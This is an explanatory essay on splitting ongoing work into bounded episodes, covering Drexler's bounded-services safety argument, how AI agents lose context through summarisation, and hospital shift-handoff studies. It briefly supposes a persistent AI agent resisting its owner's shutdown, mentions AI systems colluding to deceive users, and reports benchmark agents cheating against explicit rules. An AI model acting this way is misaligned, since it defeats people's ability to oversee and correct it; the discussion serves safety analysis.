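# What is lost when ongoing work is split into separate episodes

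## Ongoing work, bounded episodes and what can be lost between them

Much useful work has no natural end. Nurses care for patients who will never be fully well, engineers maintain software for as long as people use it, and laboratory heads choose new questions as earlier ones are answered. People nearly always do such work in pieces, such as shifts, contracts, projects or budget years. Whoever takes over a piece knows less about the work than the person who did it before, and organisations put a lot of effort into closing that gap. Some AI safety researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for a different reason. AI systems would do only jobs that end, and a long series of these jobs would cover the ongoing work.

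Suppose that an online shop has working software and that its owner wants to keep it working. She buys ten weekly sessions of help. A worker arrives on Monday, finds the code as it stands and a written task, and has five working days. On Friday the session ends. The next worker remembers nothing of it, either because a different person comes or because the worker is an AI system that starts every session with a blank memory. The owner sets these tasks:

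| Week | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stop the shop from charging some customers twice at busy hours |
| 2 | Add discount codes |
| 3 | Let customers see their past orders |
| 4 | Make product pages load in under a second |
| 5 | Add prices in a second currency |
| 6 | Add an online form for returns |
| 7 | Make the checkout faster |
| 8 | Send fewer requests to the warehouse's stock system |
| 9 | Add gift cards |
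| 10 | Prepare the shop for a one-day sale |

Keeping the shop working is an ongoing objective, a goal with no built-in end, and the owner will want it as much in week 11 as in week 1. Each session is an episode, a stretch of work with a set task, limited resources and a definite end, after which the worker keeps only what he or she wrote down. A handoff is the passing of unfinished work from one episode or worker to the next, so ten sessions involve nine handoffs. The integrator is the person, program or procedure that sets the subtasks, weighs them against each other and checks that the results fit together. The shop's owner fills this role only in part. She sets each task from the latest complaints and checks on Friday whether the worker has finished it, but she does not compare the tasks with one another or look at how the results combine.

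### The proposal for AI

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, is the main source of the AI version of this arrangement. Much of the earlier writing on advanced AI had imagined a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goal in the world. Drexler proposed thinking about services instead. For him, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program, and services typically aim at "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The online forum LessWrong includes the three bounds in its definition of the term and contrasts an AI service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period. For the worker in week 2 of the shop, the bounded result is a working discount field, the bounded resources are a fee and access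 to the code, and the bounded time is five days.

On Drexler's account, ongoing work fits the scheme because running a service breaks down into jobs that end: asking users what they need, choosing and configuring systems, supplying resources, monitoring quality, pooling data from many tasks, and upgrading. Something still has to coordinate these jobs, and he treats coordination as another service.

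His safety argument starts from a point that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A system with almost any long-term goal has reason to seek certain other things along the way: to go on existing, to keep its goal unchanged, to become more intelligent, to have better technology and to control more resources. Suppose that one persistent AI agent has the goal of keeping the shop in business for ever. If the owner switches it off, the shop loses its keeper, so the agent has a reason to stop her. Drexler points out that this reasoning needs a goal that concerns the future. A worker whose whole goal is a discount field by Friday gains nothing from still being there on Monday, and any effort it spends on its own survival comes out of the effort available for the discount field. Training that rewards quick and cheap completion would therefore tend to remove such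 behaviour. His example is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, however much intelligence goes into the translation. Richard Ngo, in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), uses the word "myopic" for services of this kind. (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services, Drexler's name for a collection of services wide enough to cover any task.)

A narrow subject does not by itself bound a task. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that a system with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could pursue that goal by converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. The safety argument therefore depends as much on the limits on time and resources as on the limit on the result.

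Forgetting contributes to safety too. A fixed system that meets each problem without any record of earlier ones makes what Drexler calls "history-blind" decisions, and several such systems have little opportunity to collude in deceiving their users. Developers can also control what a system retains by restarting it from a saved state. But the same lack of history is a problem for the shop, because the worker in week 7 doesn't know what happened in week 1. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, grants that complex work will need understanding that lasts from one context to the next, but argues that knowledge can continue without any continuing "self" that has a drive to preserve itself. He gives the example of a fleet of deployed copies that all receive updates drawn from their pooled experience, although no single copy persists.

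In his 2019 report, Drexler writes that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that coupled services might develop unintended, risky agent-like behaviour. He does not claim that bounding each service makes the collection safe.

Language models also work in episodes for a reason unrelated to safety. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long work doesn't fit in it. The software engineer Addy Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that even a window of a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) fills up, and he expects no planned window to hold a 24-hour run. The AI company Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried to get its models to build software over many sessions. Its *Effective harnesses for long running agents* (November 2025) compares the situation to a project whose engineers work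 in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift, much like the shop example.

However, such a chain of sessions is not necessarily a chain of services in Drexler's sense. If each session resumes the same open-ended goal from the previous session's notes, the system still forgets things between sessions but gains little of the protection of bounded episodes, because the goal extends beyond each session.

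### Four losses

Even if every worker in the shop is competent, honest and on time, the owner can end up worse off than if one capable person had stayed for the ten weeks.

Some of what she loses is context, meaning what a worker knows about the work that is not in the task description, such as its history, the reasons for past choices, failed attempts and unresolved worries. In week 1 the worker discovers why customers pay twice. At busy hours the bank's computer accepts a payment but takes a second or more to confirm it, and the shop's software, having received no answer, tries again. The worker adds a line that makes the software wait two seconds before retrying. In week 7 another worker, whose task is to make the checkout faster, finds the unexplained wait and deletes it. The checkout speeds up and the double charges return. One sentence beside the line would have prevented this, but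 the worker in week 1 had learned many things in five days and could not tell which of them a stranger would need six weeks later. Anthropic describes the same difficulty for its model Claude, which has to choose what to remember without knowing what work comes next.

Good notes would not help with the discount codes. In week 2 the worker can add them thoroughly by gathering every price calculation in one place, which takes four days, or copy the calculation into the checkout page, which takes one. Suppose the copy then adds half a day to each later worker's week, because anyone who changes prices, currencies or gift cards has to find and correct both versions. The shortcut saves three days in week 2 but adds four over the remaining eight weeks, and it keeps adding half a day a week for as long as the shop exists. A cross-task tradeoff means accepting a worse result on one subtask because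 the whole gains more elsewhere. Here, a slower week 2 would make the later weeks faster. The worker may know all of these figures and take the shortcut anyway, because the task was to add discount codes and the later half-days fall on other people.

Coherence is harder to see from within a single week because it depends on how the results fit together. In week 3, a worker builds a password login so that customers can look up past orders. The returns form built in week 6 also has to identify the customer, and the worker who builds it chooses a login link sent by e-mail. A customer now has two accounts with the same shop, and if she changes her address in one, the other keeps the old address. The worker in week 6 may have known about the passwords and had sound reasons to prefer links. Each login would pass a test on its own, and the owner, who checks one task each Friday, has no occasion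 to test them together.

On the day of the sale, the shop sells 300 coats from a stock of 120. In week 4, a worker had sped up the product pages by storing a copy of each page, including its stock count, for ten minutes. In week 8, another had reduced requests to the warehouse by having the checkout rely on the count shown on the page. The worker in week 10 had confirmed that the shop could handle heavy traffic. During the sale, the pages keep showing coats as in stock for minutes after they sell out, and the checkout keeps accepting orders for them.

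Each of the three workers did what the owner asked, so nobody was clearly responsible for the failure. She could reconstruct the sequence from the code's history and still find nobody who could fairly answer for it, except perhaps herself, and she had never heard of a stored page. A better record would help her explain the failure, but it would not show whose job it was to notice that the two changes conflicted. If one worker had handled all ten weeks, she would at least have known whom to ask, and that worker would have had some reason to look for the conflict before the sale.

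### Successive sessions and parallel workers

The shop splits its work over time. If the owner instead split it across workers, by hiring ten people for the same week and giving each one task from the table, the losses would be different.

When people work on the parts at the same time, context is easier to recover, at least while the work lasts. If someone wants to delete the two-second wait, the person who wrote it is still there to explain it. But coherence probably gets worse. On Monday the worker on the returns form finds no login in the code, because the worker on past orders has not built it yet, and they end up building two login systems unless they happen to talk. In successive sessions, the later worker can at least inspect what the earlier one left, but the worker in week 3 has no way to learn what the worker in week 6 will need.

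Across weeks, the tradeoff is between the present task and later ones. Within a single week, it is between people who need the same limited thing at the same moment, such as the one computer on which they can test changes safely. With successive sessions, the owner, as integrator, sees each result before she writes the next task, so she can correct her plan nine times. With ten people at once, she has to draw the boundaries between their tasks before any of them has learned anything, or interrupt the work to redraw them.

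Large projects usually split in both ways, and findings about one kind of split don't necessarily hold for the other. Drexler's case for division of labour draws mostly on specialists such as chemists and financial managers, whose daily work overlaps little, whereas the shop's ten workers all change the same code.

One view, closer to Drexler's, is that these losses are modest and that ordinary means such as good notes, sensible budgets and a competent manager recover most of them. The opposing view is that any integrator able to recover them must itself pursue the goal over an unlimited time, choosing and revising its own subtasks. On this view, the integrator has the open-ended agency that the episodes were supposed to remove.

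## How context is lost between sessions and how AI agents carry it over

Researchers can study the loss of context more closely in AI systems than in people. Apart from its general training, a language model's only information about a job is a text containing its instructions, its own reasoning, the commands it issued and their results. Researchers can stop a job halfway, replace this text with a shorter one and see whether the same model still finishes the job, as several groups did in 2026.

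Their results also apply to AI agents whose work nobody has split into episodes. When a persistent agent's history outgrows its context window, something shorter has to replace it, so the agent hands off to itself, often many times in one job. For current models, choosing between one persistent agent and a series of bounded episodes therefore partly means choosing when the handoffs happen and who writes them.

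### One handoff, step by step

Suppose the worker who stopped the shop's double charges in week 1 was an AI agent. By Friday its history would be far too long for anyone to read. Besides the reasons for the two-second wait, it would include the error reports and a failed attempt to check with the bank's computer whether a payment had already gone through. The agent has about a page to tell the next worker what matters.

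An agent that condenses its own history as it works may lose some of it. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes one such agent. Whenever the text in front of the agent exceeds a set size, a new summary replaces everything except the original instructions and the latest exchange. From the second round onwards, the new summary is based on the previous one and whatever has happened since, so the early work is available only in already condensed form.

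The agent then has to choose what to keep without being sure what later weeks will need, and this uncertainty matters more the more it has to cut. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that overly aggressive shortening can remove details that turn out to be critical. On Friday of week 1, the failed query to the bank seems not worth recording, but six weeks later it would give a worker who wants a faster checkout a reason not to try the same thing. Selection also gets worse with length, because the model that writes the summary has trouble with long texts. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), a model that has to compress 96,000 tokens attends poorly to the whole and produces short, inconsistent summaries.

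The agent must still put what it selects into words. "Fixed double charging by delaying retries" is accurate, but it leaves out the reason for the delay and makes a provisional fix sound final. A two-second delay was enough in the agent's tests, but nobody knows whether it will be enough on the day of the sale. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined agents that failed after resuming from a summary and found that many of the summaries presented a guess as an established fact. This error appeared in 56.7% of the cases where the agent stopped too early and 46.0% of those where it ran out of its allotted actions.

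Finally, the next worker reads the note and fills its gaps with assumptions. From "delaying retries" it might conclude that any delay will do and cut the wait to half a second. Among the failed runs that Chen and colleagues examined, agents repeated finished work more often when the summary had omitted something critical, by 18.2 percentage points compared with the other failures. When the summary had distorted the goal or a constraint, they more often settled on something they had not verified, by 10.5 points. These are associations among failed runs, so they suggest how the damage happens but don't prove it.

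### What a summary cannot restore

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what the reader can recover. Call the history H, the note N and the reader's conclusions R, and suppose that the reader learns about the history only through the note. Then

I(H;R) ≤ I(H;N),

where I(X;Y), the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. In plain words, no skill in reading a note can bring back a fact about the history that left no trace in the note. The same limit applies to a summary of a summary, which contains at most what the earlier summary contained.

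A capable reader may use general knowledge to guess that an unexplained wait in payment code guards against double charges, because programmers often write such waits for that reason. But it can't use the note to check that guess against what happened in week 1. The reader can also look at the code. If C stands for the code, the limit becomes I(H;R) ≤ I(H;N,C), so the reader can recover at most what the note and the code together reflect. A good note can therefore leave out anything that the work makes plain and focus on reasons, rejected alternatives and things that nobody should touch.

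The inequality concerns the amount of information and ignores how easy it is to use. A one-page summary contains less information than the hundreds of pages it was made from, but a reader with limited attention may do better with the summary. So a summary can help the next worker even though it cannot add anything about the past.

Small losses compound when each summary draws only on the one before it. If each summary keeps a given detail with probability 0.95, the detail survives 20 successive summaries with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

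| Chance that one summary keeps the detail | Chance that it survives 6 summaries (week 1 to week 7) | Chance that it survives 20 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

A log that every session can reread does not decay in this way. If each session looks up the relevant entry with probability 0.7, the chance of finding it is the same in session 20 as in session 2, and a session that fails to look does not harm the next one. On these figures, the log does better than a chain of summaries from the seventh summary onwards. However, a detail is effectively lost if nobody knows to look for it.

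The calculation assumes that every summary is equally likely to drop the detail. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured a real chain of summaries and found a less regular pattern. AI agents had to rebuild command-line programs from copies they could run but not read. The first message gave three rules against cheating, which banned copying the original, using the internet, and building a wrapper around the original or deriving the new program from it. Another model checked which rules were missing from each summary. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth, 2.41 from the fifteenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

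So about 69% of the rules survived the first summary, and 36% were left after the tenth. If every summary had lost as large a share as the first, less than 3% would have been left. After the first, each summary kept about 93% of the remaining rules, close to the 0.95 in the example. A rule that makes it into one short summary seems fairly likely to make it into the next.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The two OpenAI models in the test condensed their histories more often, so the late figures probably come mostly from models that leave out more rules.

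### Methods that AI developers use

Developers manage this in the harness, the program that calls a language model, carries out its commands and controls what text the model receives. Their methods differ mainly in what they preserve and who has to choose it.

The most common method is compaction, which replaces a long working history with a shorter summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sends the history to the model with a request to condense it. The model keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and drops repetitive output. Work resumes with the summary and the five files that the agent opened most recently. Anthropic advises developers to write the request so that the summary captures everything relevant before they work on trimming it. It considers removing old command results one of the safest forms of compaction, since an agent rarely needs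 raw output from hours ago.

Anthropic's harness of November 2025 relied instead on durable records, meaning notes, logs or files that later episodes can read. A first session, with its own instructions, prepared the project for the sessions after it. According to AI Engineer (2026), it produced a feature list, a progress file, a setup script and a repository in Git, a system that stores every version of the code. The feature list recorded whether each feature passed its tests. Every later session worked on a small part of the project and, according to Anthropic, ended with a structured update, so that the next session could quickly work out the state of the project from the progress file and the Git history. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) lists the problems that led to this design: half-built features, duplicated work and agents that declared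 the project finished too early.

The feature list doesn't lose detail the way repeated summaries do, because sessions change its flags and leave its text alone. The team stored it in JSON, a rigid data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON files. The list covers what to build and whether it works, so the reason for the two-second wait would have to go into the progress file or the Git history, and it would survive only if the worker thought to write it down.

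A more drastic method is the context reset, in which the harness clears the context window and starts a fresh agent from a written account of the current state and the next steps. Anthropic adopted resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a habit the engineers called "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, because the agent continued in the same session with a shortened history, but a reset did. Resets made the harness more complicated, used extra tokens and added delay, and they depended on the written account containing enough for the next agent to continue.

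When the engineers ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer wrapped up early, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the resets "had become dead weight". The engineers went back to one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, they also dropped the rule that the agent should build an application in separate sprints, one feature at a time. This is one company's experience with its own models, mostly in building software, but it suggests that much of the practical reason for bounded sessions can disappear from one model to the next. Drexler's safety reason for them does not depend on how well a model copes with a long session. If bounded sessions stop improving results, a developer who wants them for safety will have to accept their drawbacks without that benefit.

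Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, keeps the full record separate from what the model sees. The harness writes every event to a session log outside the context window and never rewrites it. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. The model can also retrieve any stretch of the log by its position, such as the events just before a given moment. Anthropic argues that compaction and similar methods permanently discard some of the record. With a full log, the harness can shorten the model's working text and still recover the original.

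Where a record is kept can matter as much as how complete it is. The log spares the writer from choosing what to record, but the reader has to search it. The worker in week 7 would look up the wait only if they already suspected it mattered, whereas anyone about to delete the wait would see a comment beside it in the code.

In May 2026 Anthropic added a process called dreaming. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled job that reviews past sessions, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and edits the memory that later sessions will read. Developers can let it update the memory automatically or review the changes first. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, it can read up to 100 past sessions at a time and leaves the original memory intact.

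Dreaming makes it less necessary to choose in advance what to save, because it selects with hindsight. If the worker in week 7 deleted the wait and the double charges came back, a process that read both sessions could record the connection, although only after some customers had paid twice. Dreaming also removes some of the safety that Drexler saw in forgetting.

### Summaries, logs and full histories on the same tasks

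Chen and colleagues built their test from 200 jobs that an AI agent had completed three times in a row: 79 difficult web searches, 96 repairs to real software and 25 office jobs with files and tools. They stopped one successful run of each job a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had a language model condense the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then resumed from the summary, with the files as they were when the run was stopped. It could take only as many further actions as the successful run had taken after that point. Across the twelve models tested as summary writers, the agent completed an average of 56.7% of the jobs, and 68.5% with the best one, Claude Opus 5.

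Part of this shortfall comes from how strict the test was. An agent that needed one more action than the successful run counted as a failure, though it might have needed that action even with its full history. The summaries were also very short, with room for only about 230 tokens on software tasks, where histories averaged 2,300 tokens at the quarter mark. Working harnesses usually wait until a window of several hundred thousand tokens is nearly full, then write a much longer summary. The result shows how much an agent can lose under heavy compression, but it is weaker evidence of the usual loss in practice.

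The differences between types of work are more informative. The table shows the percentage of jobs the agent completed, averaged over the twelve summary writers. In the last column, the agent had no summary and continued from the files alone.

| Point at which the history was cut | Web search, with summary | Software repair, with summary | Software repair, files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 |
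| One half | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 |
| Three quarters | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |

In a web search, nearly everything the agent has found exists only in its history, so a later cut destroys more. In software repair, the half-finished code stays on disk, so a later cut leaves less work for the next session. When the cut came a quarter of the way through, a summary gave no advantage over the files alone. At the later points it added about 14 percentage points, so the notes still contributed something that the code did not show. The shop is like software repair in that most of what each worker did is still in the code on Monday, and mainly the reasons behind it are lost.

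Salle and colleagues directly compared summaries with a complete record on much longer jobs. Their agents rebuilt programs, reproduced the results of published machine-learning papers with a ten-hour limit, and trained small language models. The researchers kept the same harness and changed only the compaction method. In one method, the agent wrote the usual summary itself. Another added a file containing the entire history and told the agent where to find it. The other three removed old command output, discarded the model's past reasoning before summarising, or had a smaller model write the summary.

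None of the alternatives did better than the ordinary summary. When the agents reproduced papers, saving the full history made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it, scoring about 0.24 instead of 0.38. Methods that discarded more sometimes lowered scores substantially. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when it lost its past reasoning and by the same amount when a smaller model wrote its summaries, while neither change made much difference to Claude Opus 4.6. The experiment covered few tasks, with two runs for each combination, and many of the error bars overlap, but it does not support the idea that a complete log by itself recovers what a summary loses. The agents may not have known what to look for in the log, or the files they had built may already have contained what they needed.

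The two experiments may differ on how harmful compaction is because the agents in the longer jobs had hours to spare and could reread their own files, whereas Chen and colleagues allowed no extra actions. Lost context probably often delays the work when a worker has the means to reconstruct it, and harms the result when the worker does not. The higher rate of repeated work after omissions fits this explanation.

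Some losses don't show up in a score. Salle and colleagues also extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 real programming sessions with AI agents. The next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A requirement to add gift cards leaves traces in the code, but "don't touch the payment module" may exist only in the conversation. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the models left out the rules against cheating even though the summary request explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The researchers suspect that a model keeps what it needs to continue, and it can continue without a prohibition. They did not show that forgetting a rule leads an agent to break it, since the cheating they observed had begun before the first summary.

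This finding favours bounded episodes in one respect. Summaries most often lose instructions about how to work and what to leave alone, which include limits on an agent's time, resources and scope. An agent that condenses its own history, including its first instructions, can therefore lose these limits. If someone restates the task and its limits for each episode, the limits don't have to pass through repeated summaries. A harness can protect a persistent agent's limits in a similar way by keeping the original instructions out of compaction, as in the arrangement described earlier, but it must also preserve prohibitions that users add during the work.

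### Harm from keeping everything in one context

Even a window large enough to hold the whole history doesn't fully remove the problem, because models use long texts less well than short ones. Anthropic calls this effect context rot, meaning that a model recalls information from its window less accurately as the number of tokens grows. In the usual design of language models, every token can attend to every other, so n tokens form n² pairs and attention spreads more thinly. Models have also seen fewer long texts than short ones in training. Anthropic describes a gradual decline that varies between models but appears in all of them. The decline may be small over some ranges. When Salle and colleagues had agents condense their histories at different lengths between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, the scores of the two models with million-token windows hardly changed.

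A single context can also do harm when it holds several unrelated jobs. *Context as a Resource* (Tian, Hu and Du, 2026) tested a single agent on a stream of coding, database and office requests that included interruptions and changes of plan. In 12 of the 150 test episodes, the user attached a caveat such as "do not modify business code" to a side request while the agent was in the middle of a code change. The caveat affected the code change too, and the agent passed 33.3% of these episodes. A system that gave each job its own context passed 91.7%. The single agent also took 28.3 seconds to answer a question about progress, because the question had to wait for its current work, while the system with separate contexts took 7.3 seconds.

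These results come from 12 episodes of a test that the researchers designed, using a system that they built. Over all 150 episodes the gap was smaller, 66.0% against 74.7%, and on the coding tasks alone the two designs tied. In a separate set of 30 episodes made up of unrelated everyday errands, the single agent passed 28 and the other system passed 27. The harm seems to arise mainly when instructions for one job arrive during another.

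Tian and colleagues did not simply cut the work into more pieces. Their system separates different jobs, but within a job the same context that clarifies the request with the user goes on to carry it out. They compared it with a design in which a coordinating model rewrites each request as a ticket for a separate worker. That design passed 66.7% of the 12 episodes with caveats, so it avoided much of the spillover, but it used nearly twice as many tokens over the full test and rejected 23.3% of the everyday errands outright. Their results favour boundaries between unrelated jobs and count against rewriting a request halfway through one. (The difficulties that arise when parallel workers change the same code are a separate matter.)

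Splitting a single job into parts can still help, but it takes longer. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, gave an agent 104 everyday tasks, many of which ended in a finished report or slide deck. In one version, a planner split each task into at most six subtasks, and each subtask passed on its answer and files but not its detailed history. This version scored 0.804 out of 1, as judged by a language model, and took 38 minutes per task on average. An agent that worked straight through scored 0.771 and took 28 minutes. Another version worked straight through, then checked the result against the original request and repaired what was missing. It also scored 0.804 and took 30 minutes. Using both subtasks and a final check raised the score to 0.821 and the time to 54 minutes. The differences in score are small for 104 tasks, and some of them may be chance. But the check improved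 the score as much as the subtasks did while adding about two minutes instead of ten, and it depended on the harness keeping the user's original request intact to the end.

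## Evidence from hospital shift handoffs

Patients need care at all hours and doctors need sleep, so hospitals have long passed unfinished work from one doctor to another every morning and evening, and sometimes in the middle of an operation. Medical researchers have measured how this affects patients since at least the 1990s, and in several trials they randomly assigned hospitals or patients to different arrangements. Their results give a rough estimate of the loss of context among capable human workers and some idea of how much a better handoff can recover.

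### What passes at a shift change

A handoff between health professionals transfers information about a patient and accountability for them, according to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*. On a ward it usually consists of a short conversation and a written sheet. The start of the night shift is especially delicate, because the night doctor looks after more patients, doesn't know most of them and has less supervision.

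Suppose a 74-year-old man with a weak heart comes to a ward with pneumonia. The day doctor takes a blood sample to check his potassium, and the laboratory will report the result at eight in the evening. She decides against giving him fluid through a drip because his heart could not cope with it. He tells her that he doesn't want a ventilator if his breathing fails. At seven she hands over to the night doctor and goes home.

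The doctor handing over may leave out a task. If she forgets to mention the blood sample, nobody may look at the result until morning. She may also pass on a decision without its reason, such as by writing only "no drip" on the sheet. When the man's blood pressure falls overnight, the night doctor knows that fluid often corrects low pressure in patients with infections, so he orders some, and the man's lungs fill with it. The worker who deleted the shop's two-second wait made the same kind of mistake, because nobody had explained what the wait was for. Or she may describe the man's present state accurately but not say what to do if it changes. When his breathing gets worse, the night doctor has minutes to decide whether to call intensive care, and he doesn't know what the man wants.

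*Variation among hospitals in the continuity of care for older hospitalized patients* argues that neither the electronic record nor the spoken handoff is likely to include everything patients and their families have told a doctor, although their values and preferences can be central to treatment decisions.

Miscommunication contributes to about two thirds of the most serious incidents that American hospitals report to the Joint Commission, which accredits them. Because that figure covers only cases that ended badly, researchers can't use it to tell how many poor handoffs did no harm, or how many of the patients would have been harmed anyway. To find that out, they have to compare patients whose care was handed off in different ways.

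### Cover by a doctor from another team

Petersen, Brennan and colleagues (1994), in *Does housestaff discontinuity of care increase the risk for preventable adverse events?*, studied all 3,146 patients admitted to the medical service of an urban teaching hospital over four months. Doctors confidentially reported unexpected complications of treatment that lengthened a patient's stay or left the patient with a disability at discharge. The researchers confirmed 124 such events, and three specialists judged 54 of them potentially preventable. The researchers then compared each of these patients with two matched patients from the same service.

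A doctor from outside the patient's usual team was in charge during 26% of the preventable events, compared with 12% among the matched patients. After the researchers adjusted for severity of illness and a history of stomach or bowel bleeding, the odds of a preventable event were 6.1 times as high under such a doctor. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is wide (1.4 to 26.7) because only about 14 of the 54 cases involved a doctor from another team. These doctors also tend to cover at night, when there are fewer senior staff, so unfamiliarity with the patient may not account for the whole difference.

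A later study, *Inpatient housestaff discontinuity of care and patient adverse events* (Fletcher, Singh and Schapira, 2016), followed patients at three sites and found no relationship between adverse events and changes of resident (a doctor in postgraduate training who does much of the daily work in a teaching hospital). *The effect of hospitalist discontinuity on adverse events* (O'Leary, Turner and Christensen, 2015) also found no apparent association for transfers between hospitalists, doctors who specialise in the care of hospital patients. Handoffs may have improved in the two decades after the 1994 study, or that study's small number of cases may have produced an unusually large estimate.

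The type of cover may matter too, because a doctor who minds another team's patients for one night has less reason to learn about them than one who takes them over for a week. In *Building continuity in handovers with shorter residency duty hours*, Arora, Reed and Fletcher (2014) recommend scheduling doctors so that, where possible, the one who takes over belongs to the patient's own team and knows the case first-hand. They also want both sender and receiver to take more responsibility for the handoff.

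Some of the loss appears as delay. *Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days* covered 95,282 patients. Those in hospital when their residents moved to another department stayed 0.2 days longer, or about five hours, and were less likely to go home on the day of the change. Getting to know a new patient is "time consuming, effortful, and imperfect", and a cautious, newly arrived doctor may prefer to wait a day before discharging them.

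### I-PASS, a standard format for handoffs

I-PASS is a checklist for handing over a patient. Its letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. For the man with pneumonia, the day doctor would first say that he might get worse overnight. She would summarise his case, including why he must not have a drip, and list the potassium result as something to check at eight. Then she would say whom to call if he needs more oxygen and that he refuses a ventilator. The night doctor would repeat the main points so that the day doctor could correct any misunderstanding before leaving.

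Nine training programmes for children's doctors in the United States and Canada tested I-PASS between 2011 and 2013, on wards outside intensive care. Each site counted medical errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then counted errors again in the same months of the following year. The two counts together covered 10,740 admissions. Errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and errors that harmed a patient fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100.

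| Type of error | Per 100 admissions before | Per 100 admissions after |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Other treatment | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| History and physical examination | 0.8 | 0 |
| Procedures | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Falls | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Infections caught in hospital | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Other, or several causes | 4.3 | 2.0 |

Falls and hospital infections depend little on what one doctor tells another, so their unchanged rates fit the idea that better communication caused the improvement. The nearly unchanged rate of unpreventable injuries (3.0 and 2.8 per 100) fits it too. The change in medication errors was small enough to be chance, which is more surprising, since a lost reason can easily lead to a wrong prescription.

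The study had no control group, so anything else that changed at these hospitals over the same months could have contributed to the fall in errors. For example, an American limit on first-year residents' shifts took effect in July 2011, while the first sites were still collecting data. The nurses who looked for errors also knew whether I-PASS was in use, although the two doctors who classified each suspected error did not. Errors in history-taking and examination fell from 43 to none, a change so complete that reviewers may have begun to label some errors differently. Handoffs improved at all nine sites, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one of the other three, they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, possibly by chance.

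Better handoffs took hardly any extra time. The spoken part went from 2.4 to 2.5 minutes per patient, and residents spent as much time with patients as before. Introducing the new handoffs took more work. Residents attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, senior doctors watched handoffs and gave feedback, and the hospitals ran a publicity campaign to keep people using the format. Because the hospitals introduced everything together, nobody can tell how much the checklist alone would have helped.

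Later work has confirmed the improvement in handoffs more clearly than the benefit to patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine targeted elements were still notably better after 18 months. They found no significant change in readmissions or the other outcomes compared. The study may have been too small to detect one, since such outcomes are much rarer than the minor errors that the children's hospitals counted. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (2025) reports that hospitals have adopted I-PASS widely, but describes how well its use lasts among experienced doctors and in other settings as an open question.

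### Fatigue and the number of handoffs

A hospital could have fewer handoffs by making shifts longer, but tired doctors make more mistakes. As an invented example, suppose that the patients on a ward suffer one error an hour while their doctor is fresh and two an hour once the doctor has worked for 16 hours. One 24-hour shift then produces 16 + 8 × 2 = 32 errors a day, plus those from one handoff. Two 12-hour shifts produce 24 errors, plus those from two handoffs. In this example, the shorter shifts are better if a handoff causes fewer than eight errors.

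But if the hospital shortens shifts without hiring anyone, each doctor on duty has more patients. Suppose this raises the error rate by 31%. The two short shifts then produce about 31.5 errors instead of 24, so they are better only if a handoff causes less than about half an error. The shorter shifts would look harmful even if the handoffs went well.

American regulators have changed their minds about this tradeoff. In 2011 the body that accredits residency programmes barred first-year residents from working more than 16 hours at a stretch, and in 2017 it again allowed shifts of 24 to 28 hours. Between those decisions, two large trials randomly assigned whole training programmes either to keep the stricter limits or to allow longer shifts. The FIRST trial, in surgery, found no difference in deaths or serious surgical complications. The iCOMPARE trial, in 63 internal medicine programmes, found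 no difference in its main outcome, deaths within 30 days. *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety* (Shea, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes the iCOMPARE trial's design.

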